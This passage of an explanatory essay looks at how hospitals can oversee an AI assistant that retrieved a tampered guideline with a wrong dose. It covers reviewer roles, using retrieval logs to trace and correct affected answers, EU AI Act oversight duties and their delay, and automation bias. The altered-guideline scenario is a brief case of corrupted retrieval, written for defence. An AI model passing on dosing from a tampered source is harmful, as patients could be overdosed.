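Giving reviewers different tasks would make their mistakes less similar. A pharmacist could judge whether the dose makes sense for the drug and the patient, preferably before seeing the AI's answer. A source checker, such as a librarian or guideline editor, could check who changed the page, which version is current and where the dose figure came from. If the publisher is unfamiliar, they could also check what other sources say about it. Both reviewers should record what they checked, or each may assume that the other verified the dose.

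When someone does find a bad document, correcting the answer in front of them is only the start. The hospital would need to:

1. Take the page out of the assistant's collection and look for copies.
2. Use the system's logs to find every answer written after the assistant retrieved the bad version, including answers that didn't cite it.
3. Correct those answers and contact the staff who received them, starting with those who may have treated a patient.
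4. Search for places where staff saved the wrong answer, such as handover notes, in case the assistant retrieves it from there later.

This is only possible if the hospital logs which version of each page the assistant retrieved. If the altered guideline supplied 200 answers and a reviewer catches one of them, the hospital can use the logs to find and correct the other 199. Reviewers could use the four inherited errors in the sample above to find all 20, if the rest came from the same documents.

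### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include certain systems used in hiring, education, public services and regulated products. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

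None of this applies yet. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that lawmakers wanted the necessary standards and guidance to be ready first. Even then, the rules might not cover the nurse's AI assistant if it only looks up hospital guidelines and doesn't count as high-risk.

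One objection to such duties is that they make reviewers responsible for errors they can't detect. The nurse could know all about automation bias, open the cited page as instructed, and find 45 mg. If she has six other patients and no second reference, her awareness won't protect this patient. The hospital could still use her training record and signature to blame her for the overdose.

The law, however, places these duties on companies and employers, not on the nurse alone. A hospital that gives her no time, no independent reference and no authority to question the answer has arguably failed to support her oversight. Responsibility can also make people more careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* found that people rewarded for accuracy relied on the AI less and overrode it more often, and cites an experiment in which accountability reduced errors of commission.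 But pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues did no better when the researchers made them accountable.

The AI's advice in the reward experiment was usually wrong, so overriding it usually helped. If only 2% of the AI answers the nurse receives are wrong and she has no better way to identify them, overriding more often would mostly mean rejecting correct doses. The objection is therefore strong against an employer who supplies only a warning and a signature box, but weaker against the law, which requires more. Much will depend on whether the coming standards specify what overseers need. Regulators could require employers to test reviewers with planted errors, using only the time and references available on a normal shift. If nearly all reviewers missed an altered dose in the test, it would be hard to blame a nurse for missing a real error.
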